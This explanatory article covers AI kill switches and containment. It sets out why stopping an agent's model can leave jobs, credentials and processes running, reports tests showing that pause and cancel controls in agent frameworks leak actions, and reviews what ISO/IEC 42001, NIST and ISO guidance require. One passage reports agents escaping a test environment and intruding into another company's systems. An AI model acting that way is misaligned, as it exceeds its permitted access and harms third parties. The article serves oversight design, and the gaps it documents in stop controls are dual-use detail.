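# Kill switches and containment for deployed AI systems, and what management standards require for incidents and human intervention

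## What has to be stopped when a language model is deployed

A kill switch is a control, or a set of controls, that quickly halts a machine or its ability to act. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In 2026, politicians in the United States proposed requiring something similar for artificial intelligence. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes them as a way for organisations to rapidly shut down the processes they believe are contributing to a harmful event. In a factory, one switch can shut down every machine on the floor. For AI, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg says in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's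 September 2026 article in Scientific American.

The first difficulty is identifying what to stop. A large language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. A company that deploys one surrounds it with other software, and much of that software can keep running after the model stops.

### The parts of a deployed system and who controls them

An online shop might use a language model to handle complaints. When a customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a refund, the message first reaches a gateway, software that checks who is calling, enforces usage limits and passes the request to the inference servers. These are computers with specialised chips that perform inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs. They hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Usually, many servers hold copies of the same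 weights so that they can handle many customers' requests at once.

The model outputs only text. A chatbot sends that text to the customer and waits for the next message. The shop, however, has built an agent, which is a language model in a software loop that lets it take actions through tools over many steps. If the model's text contains a request to look up an order, the loop runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This may happen dozens of times for one complaint.

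Each tool needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that the shop's database and payment firm accept. According to *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents now routinely log in to servers and query databases with credentials equivalent to a person's, often for minutes at a time with nobody watching each step. The server cannot distinguish the agent from the human whose key it holds. The loop may also write notes to a memory that persists between conversations and queue jobs for later, such as checking in 24 hours whether the carrier has found the parcel.

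No single party controls all of this. The provider develops and supplies the AI system, the deployer (here the shop) uses it in its own operations, and a cloud host often owns the machines. Who controls what usually depends on whether the provider runs the model and the deployer calls it, or the deployer has downloaded the weights and runs the model itself.

| Part | Deployer calls the provider's model | Deployer runs downloaded weights |
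|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Deployer for its own traffic; provider for all its customers' traffic | Deployer |
| Inference servers | Provider, often on a cloud host's machines | Deployer, often on a cloud host's machines |
| Model weights | Provider | Deployer, who holds its own copy |
| Agent loop and memory | Deployer, or the provider if it sells a hosted agent | Deployer |
| Tools | Deployer, and outside firms whose services the tools call | The same |
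| Credentials | Whoever issued them: deployer, outside firm or user | The same |
| Queued jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler, usually the deployer | The same |
| Power and network | Whoever runs the data centre | The same |

Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control over a given switch the "intervention owner", and note that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In the shop's case, the provider can refuse the shop's calls to the model but does not hold the payment keys, which the shop can revoke. The shop cannot turn off the provider's servers.

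The customer has the least control. Closing the chat window may or may not stop the work behind it, depending on how the shop built the loop that runs the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, grades them on a five-level scale of autonomy, and at the top level the user can only observe. The index also records whether each agent has stop or abort controls, which it describes as relevant for agents that run continuously or start on a trigger.

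### Why ending the model call can leave an agent's work running

With a plain chatbot, ending inference ends the activity. The customer may already have read a bad answer, but nothing further happens.

An agent leaves more behind when its model is cut off. The follow-up job stays in the shop's queue and will start at its scheduled time. If that job is a script the agent wrote earlier, it can run without the model. An account the agent opened with an outside service has its own password, which still works after the shop revokes the agent's original key. A transaction may be half done, with the refund paid and the order still open.

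Stopping an agent can also leave other programs running. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which each agent is an ordinary operating-system process. The agent can create child processes and give each a sub-task to work on in the background, so whoever kills the parent has to account for the children too. For reasons like these, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls termination "nontrivial" for agents and proposes fixed clean-up rules that cancel in-flight tool requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and save a final audit record.

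Work can continue after an agent has been paused or has finished, even if the agent does not resist. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 16 agents running simulation jobs under a supervisor that could pause or kill them. During a 10.2-second pause, no agent sent a request to the model, and the running simulation processes also stopped, but one model request sent before the pause still completed. In a separate mishap, agents ran a text-processing command without naming an input file. The command waited for input that never came, which kept two agents' processes alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after the agents had replied.

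Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the problem more systematically in agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build agent loops. These frameworks have controls for pausing a run until a person approves an action, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. An operator would assume that once a run has paused or stopped, none of the actions under control takes effect. Khan checked this assumption with minimal test programs that contained no language model. It did not fully hold in any of the six widely used frameworks tested: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

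The most common fault, which Khan calls a sibling leak, appeared in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. When a single step of the agent's plan has two parallel branches, one waiting for approval and one sending an e-mail, the framework suspends only the waiting branch. The e-mail goes out while the operator is still reading the approval request, and clicking "reject" cannot undo it. A tool already running in its own thread could also finish its work after the operator had seen confirmation that the run was cancelled. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported a timeout, and in both versions of LangGraph an action completed before a pause could be repeated when the run resumed.

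Khan's experiments show that a pause in these frameworks can fail to pause everything, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary business. When Khan put real models in charge of unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, and a leak followed every time a model produced the parallel plan that triggers it. But in a separate measurement, models produced such plans at most 14% of the time. On a benchmark of more natural customer-service tasks, they made their changes one after another, so the flaw was not triggered.

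Khan's measure of when an action has happened, the commit point, is useful well beyond these tests. It is the moment after which the tool cannot undo the action by itself, such as when the mail system has accepted a message or a payment request has gone through. A stop has to arrive before that point to prevent the harm, because a later one can only prevent further harm.

### Five meanings of "kill switch"

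People use "kill switch" for interventions of very different sizes. The smallest is overriding a single output. For example, when an agent that handles a shop's complaints decides to refund $400, a staff member can reject the refund, and the agent carries on with the next complaint.

Stopping a session ends one conversation or one run of an agent while others continue. MuleSoft, a software firm that is part of Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

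A deployer can also withdraw a feature. The shop might switch off refunds for every customer but let the agent keep answering questions about opening hours. Withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it, in every product built on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this on June 12, 2026. The US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

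The last option is to cut the power or the network. This can be simple for a company that controls its own servers. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall. Vermeer considered doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Powerful systems run across many computers, so, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. Feldgoise and colleagues count disconnecting either one chip or a whole data centre as a kill switch, but disconnecting a data centre also shuts down everything else running there.

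Legislation uses several of these meanings. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. DW reports that its sponsors also want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order a shutdown. A company could meet the EU requirement with a button on one employee's screen and still be unprepared for a shutdown order from the government. Human intervention is a broader term that covers a person overriding an output, taking over a task, restricting the system or stopping it.

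### Stopping, containing and rolling back

Descriptions of kill switches often include isolating an agent and reverting its changes, as well as halting it. TechTarget, a trade publication, lists all three as parts of one kill-switch design. The differences matter in an emergency because each measure leaves something different running.

Stopping ends the system's computation or its ability to act. Containment limits what a misbehaving system can reach or affect, whether or not anyone has switched it off. If the shop revokes the agent's payment key, the agent may go on reasoning about refunds but can't pay them. Sometimes a victim can only contain a system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from,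 and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own infrastructure but could not switch off a model running on someone else's.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, prompt or configuration. It suits faults caused by a recent change, such as a new instruction that made the agent too generous. The earlier version keeps running, so a rollback doesn't stop anything by itself. TechTarget also uses the word for reversing changes in files and databases, which is a separate process and cannot recall a payment after its commit point. Whichever measure the shop chooses, customers will still be writing in, so it needs a fallback, which is the system or manual process that takes over the work when the AI stops.

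### What a management system standard covers

Buyers and regulators rarely get to inspect a stop control themselves and often see a certificate instead. The most relevant one here is for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

ISO (2023) is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes and not for how any product must perform. It defines a management system as the interrelated elements with which an organisation establishes policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. These elements include structure, responsibilities, planning and operation. An organisation chooses the controls it needs based on its own risk assessment and records them in a statement of applicability, where it must also justify leaving out any control on the standard's reference list. Two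 certified companies may therefore have quite different controls. The standard's definition of a control includes the caution that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

An organisation can audit itself, or a customer or an independent body can audit it, but only the independent audit can lead to certification. ISO writes the standards but does not issue certificates. Under its rules for certification bodies (ISO, 2015), certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. For AI management systems, ISO (2025) adds that the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified shop has shown an auditor that it manages its AI in an orderly way, but has not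 proved that its refund agent halts when someone presses the stop button.

What an auditor can insist on depends on the wording of the standard. "Shall" indicates a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability. If a standard read "the organisation shall test its stop controls every year", an auditor who found no test could record a failure to conform. With "should" instead, the organisation could skip the test and still conform. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that certification is possible only against a document that contains requirements, which ISO/IEC 42001 does.

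### What must hold for a stop to work when it is needed

A working stop switch is not enough, because someone also has to use it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, illustrates this with an escalator accident at a station near Boston. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of the escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

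Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice with four dimensions: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The article also examines reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was judged possible, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Such judgements are weak evidence, especially when models make them from incident reports, but the difference suggests that better engineering would help in only some cases.

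For a stop to work when someone needs it, the whole stop path has to work. This path is the chain of people, software and permissions that runs from the decision to stop to the moment the system has halted. At the shop, someone has to notice the bad refunds while there is still money to save, and that person needs the authority to act or a quick way to reach whoever has it. The control has to work under the system's load at that time, and it has to cover the queue, the keys and the child processes as well as the model. Someone then has to check that the refunds have stopped.

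## Checking what ISO/IEC 42001 requires for incidents and human override

No clause or listed control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified organisation to have a working mechanism for stopping its AI system, set a time limit for stopping it, or hold drills. The organisation may still have to do all three, because it must implement whatever controls it finds necessary in its own risk assessment. A buyer or regulator therefore has to read a company's documents alongside the standard to find out what that company must do.

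### The text in force in 2026

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. In mid-2026 it was still the current edition, and ISO's catalogue showed no amendment. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). According to the European foreword to ISO/IEC (2023), the standards body CEN also approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026, and national bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. BSI published the British version as *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) and recommends it to organisations operating in or with the UK. A certificate against the 2026 European version therefore covers the same requirements as one against the 2023 original.

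ISO is also preparing guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, guidance on human oversight of AI systems, and a list of data elements for reporting AI incidents. The oversight guidance had reached its final draft by mid-2026, while the other two projects were at an early stage. None of the three amends the standard.

### What the clauses and controls require

Every organisation that seeks a certificate must meet clauses 4 to 10. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, such as keeping event logs, and an organisation may leave out any control if it can justify doing so. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control.

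Clause 10.2 comes closest to a general duty to respond when something goes wrong. It applies to a nonconformity, which the standard defines as a failure to fulfil a requirement. The organisation must react and, as applicable, act to control and correct the problem and deal with its consequences. It must also consider whether it needs to remove the cause, which involves checking whether similar problems exist or could arise. It must then take any action needed, review whether that action worked, and keep records of the problem and the response.

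If an online shop's agent starts paying refunds twice, "control" could well mean switching the agent off. But the clause does not mention shutdown, and it sets no deadline for any of the steps.

It is also unclear whether every incident counts as a nonconformity. The standard's own 26 definitions include "nonconformity" but not "incident". Its definition of a requirement covers expectations that are "generally implied", so the shop could hardly deny that it was required to pay each refund only once. It is more debatable whether an agent breaches a requirement by giving a customer accurate but unwise advice.

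The Annex A controls that bear most directly on incidents and intervention are these:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles | Define and allocate AI roles and responsibilities according to its needs | Whether anyone may stop the system |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Document what the system's ongoing operation needs, such as monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Whether operation includes stopping |
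| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep event logs, at the least while the system is in use | Whether anyone reads them in time to act |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts | How quickly a report reaches someone who can act on it |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Document a plan for telling users about incidents | How to deal with the incident itself |
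| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | Divide life-cycle responsibilities among itself, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | Which party stops which part |

A.8.4 is the only one of the 38 controls that mentions incidents, and it requires only a communication plan. A company could satisfy it with an e-mail template, even if it had no way to stop an incident.

Clause 5.3 goes further than A.3.2 on authority. It requires top management to assign both responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles", and no organisation can opt out of it. But the organisation decides which roles are relevant, so the clause does not guarantee that anyone has the authority to halt the system.

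A.10.2 matters most where several companies run parts of one system, as the shop and the model's provider do. A written division of responsibilities is a natural place to set out who does what in an emergency, but an organisation can meet the control without addressing emergencies. Clause 8.1 separately requires the organisation to control externally provided services relevant to its AI management system.

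Neither A.4.6 nor A.6.2.4 requires a stop control. A.4.6 requires an organisation to document the people who work on the system, including those who decommission it, but decommissioning is a planned retirement. A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define measures for verifying and validating its system. The organisation chooses those measures, so it may include a test of its stop control but doesn't have to. Annex A addresses timing only for how long to keep impact assessments and how often to review the AI policy.

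NIST, the US standards agency, matched each outcome in its AI risk framework to sections of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The outcomes include one on deactivating AI systems and another that a system "can fail safely". For the second, NIST listed the sections on event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. In the published text, none of those sections requires a system to fail safely.

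### Where stopping appears in the guidance

Annex B's guidance on technical documentation (B.6.2.7) does address stopping. It suggests a plan for managing failures, which can include a rollback plan and "turning off features of the AI system". It also suggests describing the functions that let users or operators influence the system, and recording who handles the effects of a failure.

Two other passages deal with overriding the system. B.8.2 lists "how and when to override the system" among the information an organisation can give users. B.9.3 describes one form of human oversight in which reviewers check outputs and have the authority to override the system's decisions, though rejecting one refund this way leaves the agent running.

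The guidance in B.8.4 allows a company to handle AI incidents through its existing incident management process. That makes sense if the company already has engineers on call for website failures. Those engineers would also need to know that cutting off the model can leave an agent's queued jobs running, but the guidance is not that specific. It does advise the company to understand its duties to notify users and authorities, since a law or contract may set a timeline.

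All of these suggestions use "can", and the general advice around them mostly uses "should", so none of it is worded as a requirement.

Annex B is labelled "normative", which normally marks material as part of the standard's binding content, yet it repeats the Annex A controls with "should" in place of "shall". KANBrief (2015), a newsletter on occupational safety and standards, warned that a careless choice between such verbs leaves unintended room for interpretation. The control on data preparation is an example, because it keeps "shall" while the other controls in Annex B use "should".

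Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider the guidance in Annex B when it implements its controls. The organisation may then modify the guidance or replace it with its own approach. Under Annex B, it does not have to justify following or ignoring the guidance in its statement of applicability, the document that lists its chosen controls. An auditor can therefore ask for evidence that the shop considered Annex B and record a nonconformity if it never did, but not just because the shop has no rollback plan.

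### How a risk assessment can exclude a control or make a stop mandatory

To choose its controls, an organisation first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, and how likely that is. For the risks it decides to treat, it must determine all the necessary controls, compare them with Annex A to check that it has missed none, and add others if Annex A is not enough. A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

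A company compares its controls with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any, but it does not have to adopt the whole list. Under clause 6.1.3, it can justify excluding a control because its risk assessment does not find the control necessary, or because no applicable outside rule requires it. It can exclude control objectives for one system and keep them for another. A firm that uses AI only to sort its own archive might reasonably do without a channel for outsiders to report harm.

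The same clause can make a stop mandatory. Suppose the shop estimates that a faulty agent could pay out $50,000 in wrong refunds in an hour, but its own criteria allow a loss of at most $5,000. It might conclude it needs a control that halts all refunds within five minutes. Annex A has no such control, so the shop adds one to its statement of applicability.

From then on, clause 8.1 requires the shop to implement the operational controls it has chosen and to monitor whether they are effective. Clause 8.3 requires it to carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that the plan works. A shop that has never tried its stop control would find it hard to show that it had verified a five-minute limit. The standard still lets the shop decide how and how often to test.

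Outside rules can have a similar effect. For example, the EU requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, so a company subject to that rule could not justify leaving out a stop by saying that no outside rule requires one.

### What an auditor could record against a certified shop

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) contains the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on the general rules for certifying any management system. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, the Indian accreditation board that assesses certifiers, sets out both sets of rules. Under these rules, certification begins with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, auditors study the design of the management system. In stage 2, they examine whether the company has implemented it effectively and follows its own policies, objectives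 and procedures. Surveillance audits follow in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the third.

An auditor must record every nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence for it, so they cannot record one just because the shop's arrangements seem unsafe.

Suppose the shop is certified and the certificate covers its refund agent. The shop's statement of applicability includes the six controls in the table above, but no stop control. One Saturday the agent starts paying refunds twice. Nobody on duty can stop it, and the payments continue until an engineer arrives on Monday. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor finds that some of the documents and capabilities they look for are missing.

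| What is missing | Nonconformity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A justification for leaving out another Annex A control | Yes | Clause 6.1.3 requires one |
| Records of the double refunds and the shop's response | Yes | Clause 10.2 requires them |
| Defined and allocated AI roles | Yes | A.3.2 |
| Any decision on when to log the agent's activity | Yes | A.6.2.8 |
| A way for customers to report harm | Yes | A.8.3 |
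| A plan for telling users about incidents | Yes | A.8.4 |
| A division of responsibilities with the model's provider | Yes | A.10.2 |
| A control that halts the agent | No | No requirement names one |
| A weekend employee with authority to halt it | No | The shop decides which roles it needs |
| A maximum time for stopping | No | No requirement sets one |
| Practice in stopping the agent | No | No requirement calls for drills |
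| A way to cancel refunds already in the queue | No | No requirement covers queued work |

Each "no" can become a "yes" if the shop has committed itself to the item, because auditors check a company against its own processes and documentation as well as the standard. If the shop's procedures require a practice stop every quarter and it has held none since spring, the auditor can record that failure. Unfortunately, a company that promises more exposes itself to more findings, so a cautious compliance manager may prefer to put fewer commitments in writing.

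The auditor can also challenge the risk assessment. One objective of an AI audit in NABCB's checklist is to ensure that the client has used that assessment to identify the necessary controls. If the shop rated runaway refunds as an unacceptable risk but chose no control that would reduce it, the auditor can cite clause 6.1.3, which requires the shop to determine all necessary controls. If the shop never considered runaway refunds, the auditor can question whether the assessment reflects what the shop does. The certifier must also check that the assessment covers services partly outside the management system, which would include a model hosted by another company.

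Even then, the auditor cannot insist on a kill switch. The shop might instead cap daily refunds or have a person approve each payment, and either could be a reasonable way to treat the risk. Certifiers are not allowed to recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems, because they would later be judging their own advice.

Clause 10.2 gives the auditor a stronger basis for challenging the shop after the weekend of double refunds. It requires the shop to determine what caused them and to take corrective action appropriate to their effects. The auditor would have reason to question a fix that corrected the refund code but did not address why the payments ran until Monday. However, the clause applies only after the damage is done, and the shop still chooses the remedy.

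The rules do require auditors who can raise such questions. Each must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of experience with AI. The team must also be able to trace signs of seriously harmful incidents back to the relevant parts of the management system. But auditors work from samples, and a client may withhold confidential records, including records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the system adequately without those records, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

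A company can lose its certificate over a serious finding. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. After certification, it may investigate complaints through short-notice or unannounced audits. It must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. The general rules also state that a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit", so a valid certificate does not show that the company has met a legal duty to provide a stop button.

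A prospective customer of the shop can learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate. The certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on, and clause 6.1.3 requires the company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The customer can ask for that version and check whether it lists a stop control. If it does, the customer can then request the record showing how the company verified that control.

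### The argument for leaving the stop to risk assessment

Defenders of the standard can reply that management standards are meant to work this way. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a government authority, and its introduction describes a risk-based approach that matches the level of control to the use. A universal five-minute limit would be pointless for a program that sorts holiday photographs. In a hospital, abruptly stopping the software that ranks emergency patients might do more harm than letting it run under closer supervision. On this view, a company that assesses these risks honestly will design a better way to stop its system than a committee could prescribe for everyone.

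That is a good argument against a standard button or a standard time limit, but it depends heavily on the company's foresight and candour. The company sets the risk criteria, assesses the risks and accepts the remaining risk, and an outsider examines a sample of the results. The shop in the example failed to stop its agent because nobody there had imagined needing to on a Saturday. A process that starts from the risks a company identifies is weakest when the company has overlooked one.

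The standard does not leave everything to risk assessment. It requires every certified organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It also suggests minimum content for the control on operation and monitoring, and specifies that event logs should cover at least the phase when the system is in use. The standard could have included stopping the system in the minimum for operation without prescribing a method or speed, and a company with a harmless system could still have excluded the control with a justification. The risk-based approach explains why the standard does not tell companies how to stop their systems, but not why they don't have to record whether they can stop them.

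## Adding the human intervention duties in NIST guidance, technical standards and EU law

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide whether it needs a way to stop its AI system, but a voluntary NIST framework recommends having mechanisms to deactivate a system and people responsible for using them. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to make it possible to halt them, though many business uses of a language model, including the online shop's refund agent, fall outside this duty. Neither the framework nor the Act specifies details such as what counts as a safe state, so a company has to turn to technical standards for these, and some of those standards are still drafts.

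### Deactivation in NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that any organisation can use. Its main part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists desired outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Some users work towards every outcome, while others choose the ones that suit their resources.

Manage 2.4 deals most directly with stopping a system. An organisation that achieves this outcome has mechanisms "in place and applied" to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and has assigned responsibilities that people understand. NIST's companion Playbook explains superseding as bypassing, according to the copy of its entry in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*. For the shop, superseding could mean that staff handle refunds by hand while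 the agent stays on. Disengaging could mean cutting the agent off from the payment system, and deactivating could mean shutting it down.

The certified shop whose agent kept paying refunds all weekend could not claim to have achieved Manage 2.4. Manage 2.4 also has a broad trigger, since paying a refund twice is inconsistent with the agent's intended use even if nobody foresaw it.

Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from risks that an organisation discovers only when they appear. Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers appeal and override, incident response, recovery and decommissioning. Under Manage 4.3, the organisation tells affected communities about incidents and errors, and follows and documents its processes for dealing with them.

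Two outcomes under the other functions also matter for stopping a system. Under Measure 2.6, a system should be able to fail safely, and the safety metrics include response times for failures. This is the closest the framework comes to a time limit, but each organisation decides how fast its response must be. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes in case a high-risk system from another company fails. A business whose product ran on Claude Fable 5 could have used such a plan when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026.

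NIST's comparison of its AI Risk Management Framework with ISO/IEC 42001 gives little reason to assume that a company certified to the standard already meets these outcomes. NIST matched Manage 2.4 to four sections of the standard's final draft, which cover intended use, information for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design and development. All four are in the guidance of Annex B, which a certified company must consider but does not have to follow. NIST did not match Manage 2.4 to clause 5.3, which is mandatory and covers assigning authority. Manage 2.3 has a firmer counterpart, because NIST matched it to the mandatory clauses on risk treatment and corrective action.

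### Suggested actions for generative AI

In July 2024, NIST published a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Under Manage 2.4, NIST suggests four actions. An organisation should:

- set criteria that warrant deactivating a system, in line with the risks it tolerates, and review them regularly;
- escalate an incident to its risk management authority when it meets those criteria, either for one use of the system or for the whole system;
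- have procedures for fixing the problem and give stakeholders a timeline;
- plan how to tell people about a deactivation, including the reasons, workarounds, alternative processes and the removal of users' access.

For the shop, a criterion might be five duplicate refunds within an hour. With that threshold written down, an employee on the Saturday shift would not have to decide whether the problem was serious enough to wake a manager.

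All four actions concern decisions and communication. None covers building the switch or checking that it works, which would come under the general outcome. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST suggests practising incident response plans for harmful content and, after an incident, assessing whether people followed the response process and whether it was effective. It also advises recording near misses and cases where operators overrode the system's decisions. A drill that tests whether the refund agent halts would fit the spirit of this advice, although the suggestion to practise covers only inappropriate or harmful content.

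The profile also recommends that response plans include contact points and a notification format, so that a company can reach others in the chain of suppliers and customers. The shop would need such contacts at its model provider and its payment firm.

The four deactivation actions don't mention what remains after an agent's model call ends, such as its credentials, queued jobs and child processes. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a separate profile that adapts the framework to AI agents and adds to its advice on shutdown. Like NIST's own profile, it is not binding.

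The Playbook offers suggestions for each outcome, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few as they like. For Manage 2.4, they include keeping backup systems ready, setting thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, and preserving material for forensic and legal review. NIST also cautions that performance inconsistent with the intended use does not always increase risk. For example, if the shop's agent strays into answering questions about gardening, the shop might reasonably leave it running until Monday.

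In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described a new version as in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook once the framework is finished. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's outcomes on stopping AI systems do not mention those subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change them. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, where stopping a system abruptly could itself be dangerous.

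### What makes a system controllable

NIST recommends being able to deactivate a system but does not describe the properties a system needs for that to work. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) describes those properties. This technical specification is in its first edition and is mainly guidance for designers and users.

On this account, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions to change that state. Engineers would call the first condition observability. Agent frameworks that report a run as cancelled while one of its tools is still working fall short of that condition, even if the stop button responds.

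The specification uses several terms that help in describing a stop:

| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC TS 8200 | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised human or other external agent that performs a control | The employee on duty, or a program that blocks payments above a limit |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control | The command that pauses the job queue |
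| Span of control | The control points that serve a specific purpose | Everything needed to halt refunds: queue, agent loop and payment key |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | No refunds in progress and none waiting to run |
| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or execute feasible instructions | An overloaded server that ignores the stop command |

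The specification lists lost communication and limited resources among the causes of a system being out of control, so the term covers ordinary faults and does not require the system to be resisting anyone.

Under the specification's definition of a safe state, switching a system off isn't enough if harm follows. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe. If the shop halts its agent midway through a refund and nobody knows whether the money was sent, the system remains in an unsafe state until somebody finds out.

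Safety is separate from working properly. In the specification's example, a credit system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed at its job, but it is not necessarily in an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while working exactly as its designers specified.

Designers should identify the states a system ought to be able to reach and test that it reaches them. Each state should last long enough to test, and qualified people should be able to observe it through means such as logs. According to the specification, nobody can determine in advance all the possible outputs of a model built with deep learning, the technique behind language models, so unidentified states may always exist. The shop can't list everything its agent might write, but it can define a target state for the software around the model, in which the queue is paused,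 the payment key is revoked and no transfer is pending.

A control is effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span of control and has acceptable side effects. ISO/IEC notes that some side effects are irreversible, as with a refund that has passed its commit point. Under the specification, a system that fails to reach the intended state can return to its original state and either retry or stay there. That makes sense for a vehicle that fails to change speed, but it is poor advice for an emergency stop, because the original state is the one the operator was trying to end, and a failed stop needs another way to halt the system.

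### Handing control to a person

The alternative to letting the agent continue is often for a person to take over. ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls this a transfer of control and divides it into engagement, in which a new controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement, in which a controller releases them. The transfer does not itself apply any control, so the shop should not count it as a completed stop. An employee who takes charge of the refund system must still use one of the controls to stop a payment.

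Transferring control and exercising it both take time, energy and material, and both affect the surroundings. Suppose the shop stops its agent while 400 complaints are open. The transfer involves reaching the employee and giving them access. Halting the refunds has further effects, such as making customers wait longer for their money. Designers who account only for the effects of the halt may build a button that works instantly but requires a login that takes twenty minutes to obtain.

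Uncertainty can arise on both sides of a handover. The agent's record may be incomplete, and the employee may not know which customers have already received a refund. ISO/IEC advises designing the process to remove or reduce such uncertainty, and an engagement can include a confirmation that the new controller has taken over. Ideally, the transfer interrupts the system as little as possible and stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity, though the specification does not quantify those limits.

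The TS 8200 clause on verification and validation covers functional testing of controllability, which checks whether a control does what it should, and non-functional testing, which checks qualities such as how quickly it does so. It also covers retrospective validation, and annexes give examples of how to document the results. This is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to follow TS 8200 unless it has committed to doing so, for example in a contract.

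ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025) extends TS 8200, which allows a controller to be a program, to cover human control and monitoring. The public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and the project had reached its final draft by mid-2026. As guidance, the document will help organisations arrange oversight but will not require them to have a way to stop a system.

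### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

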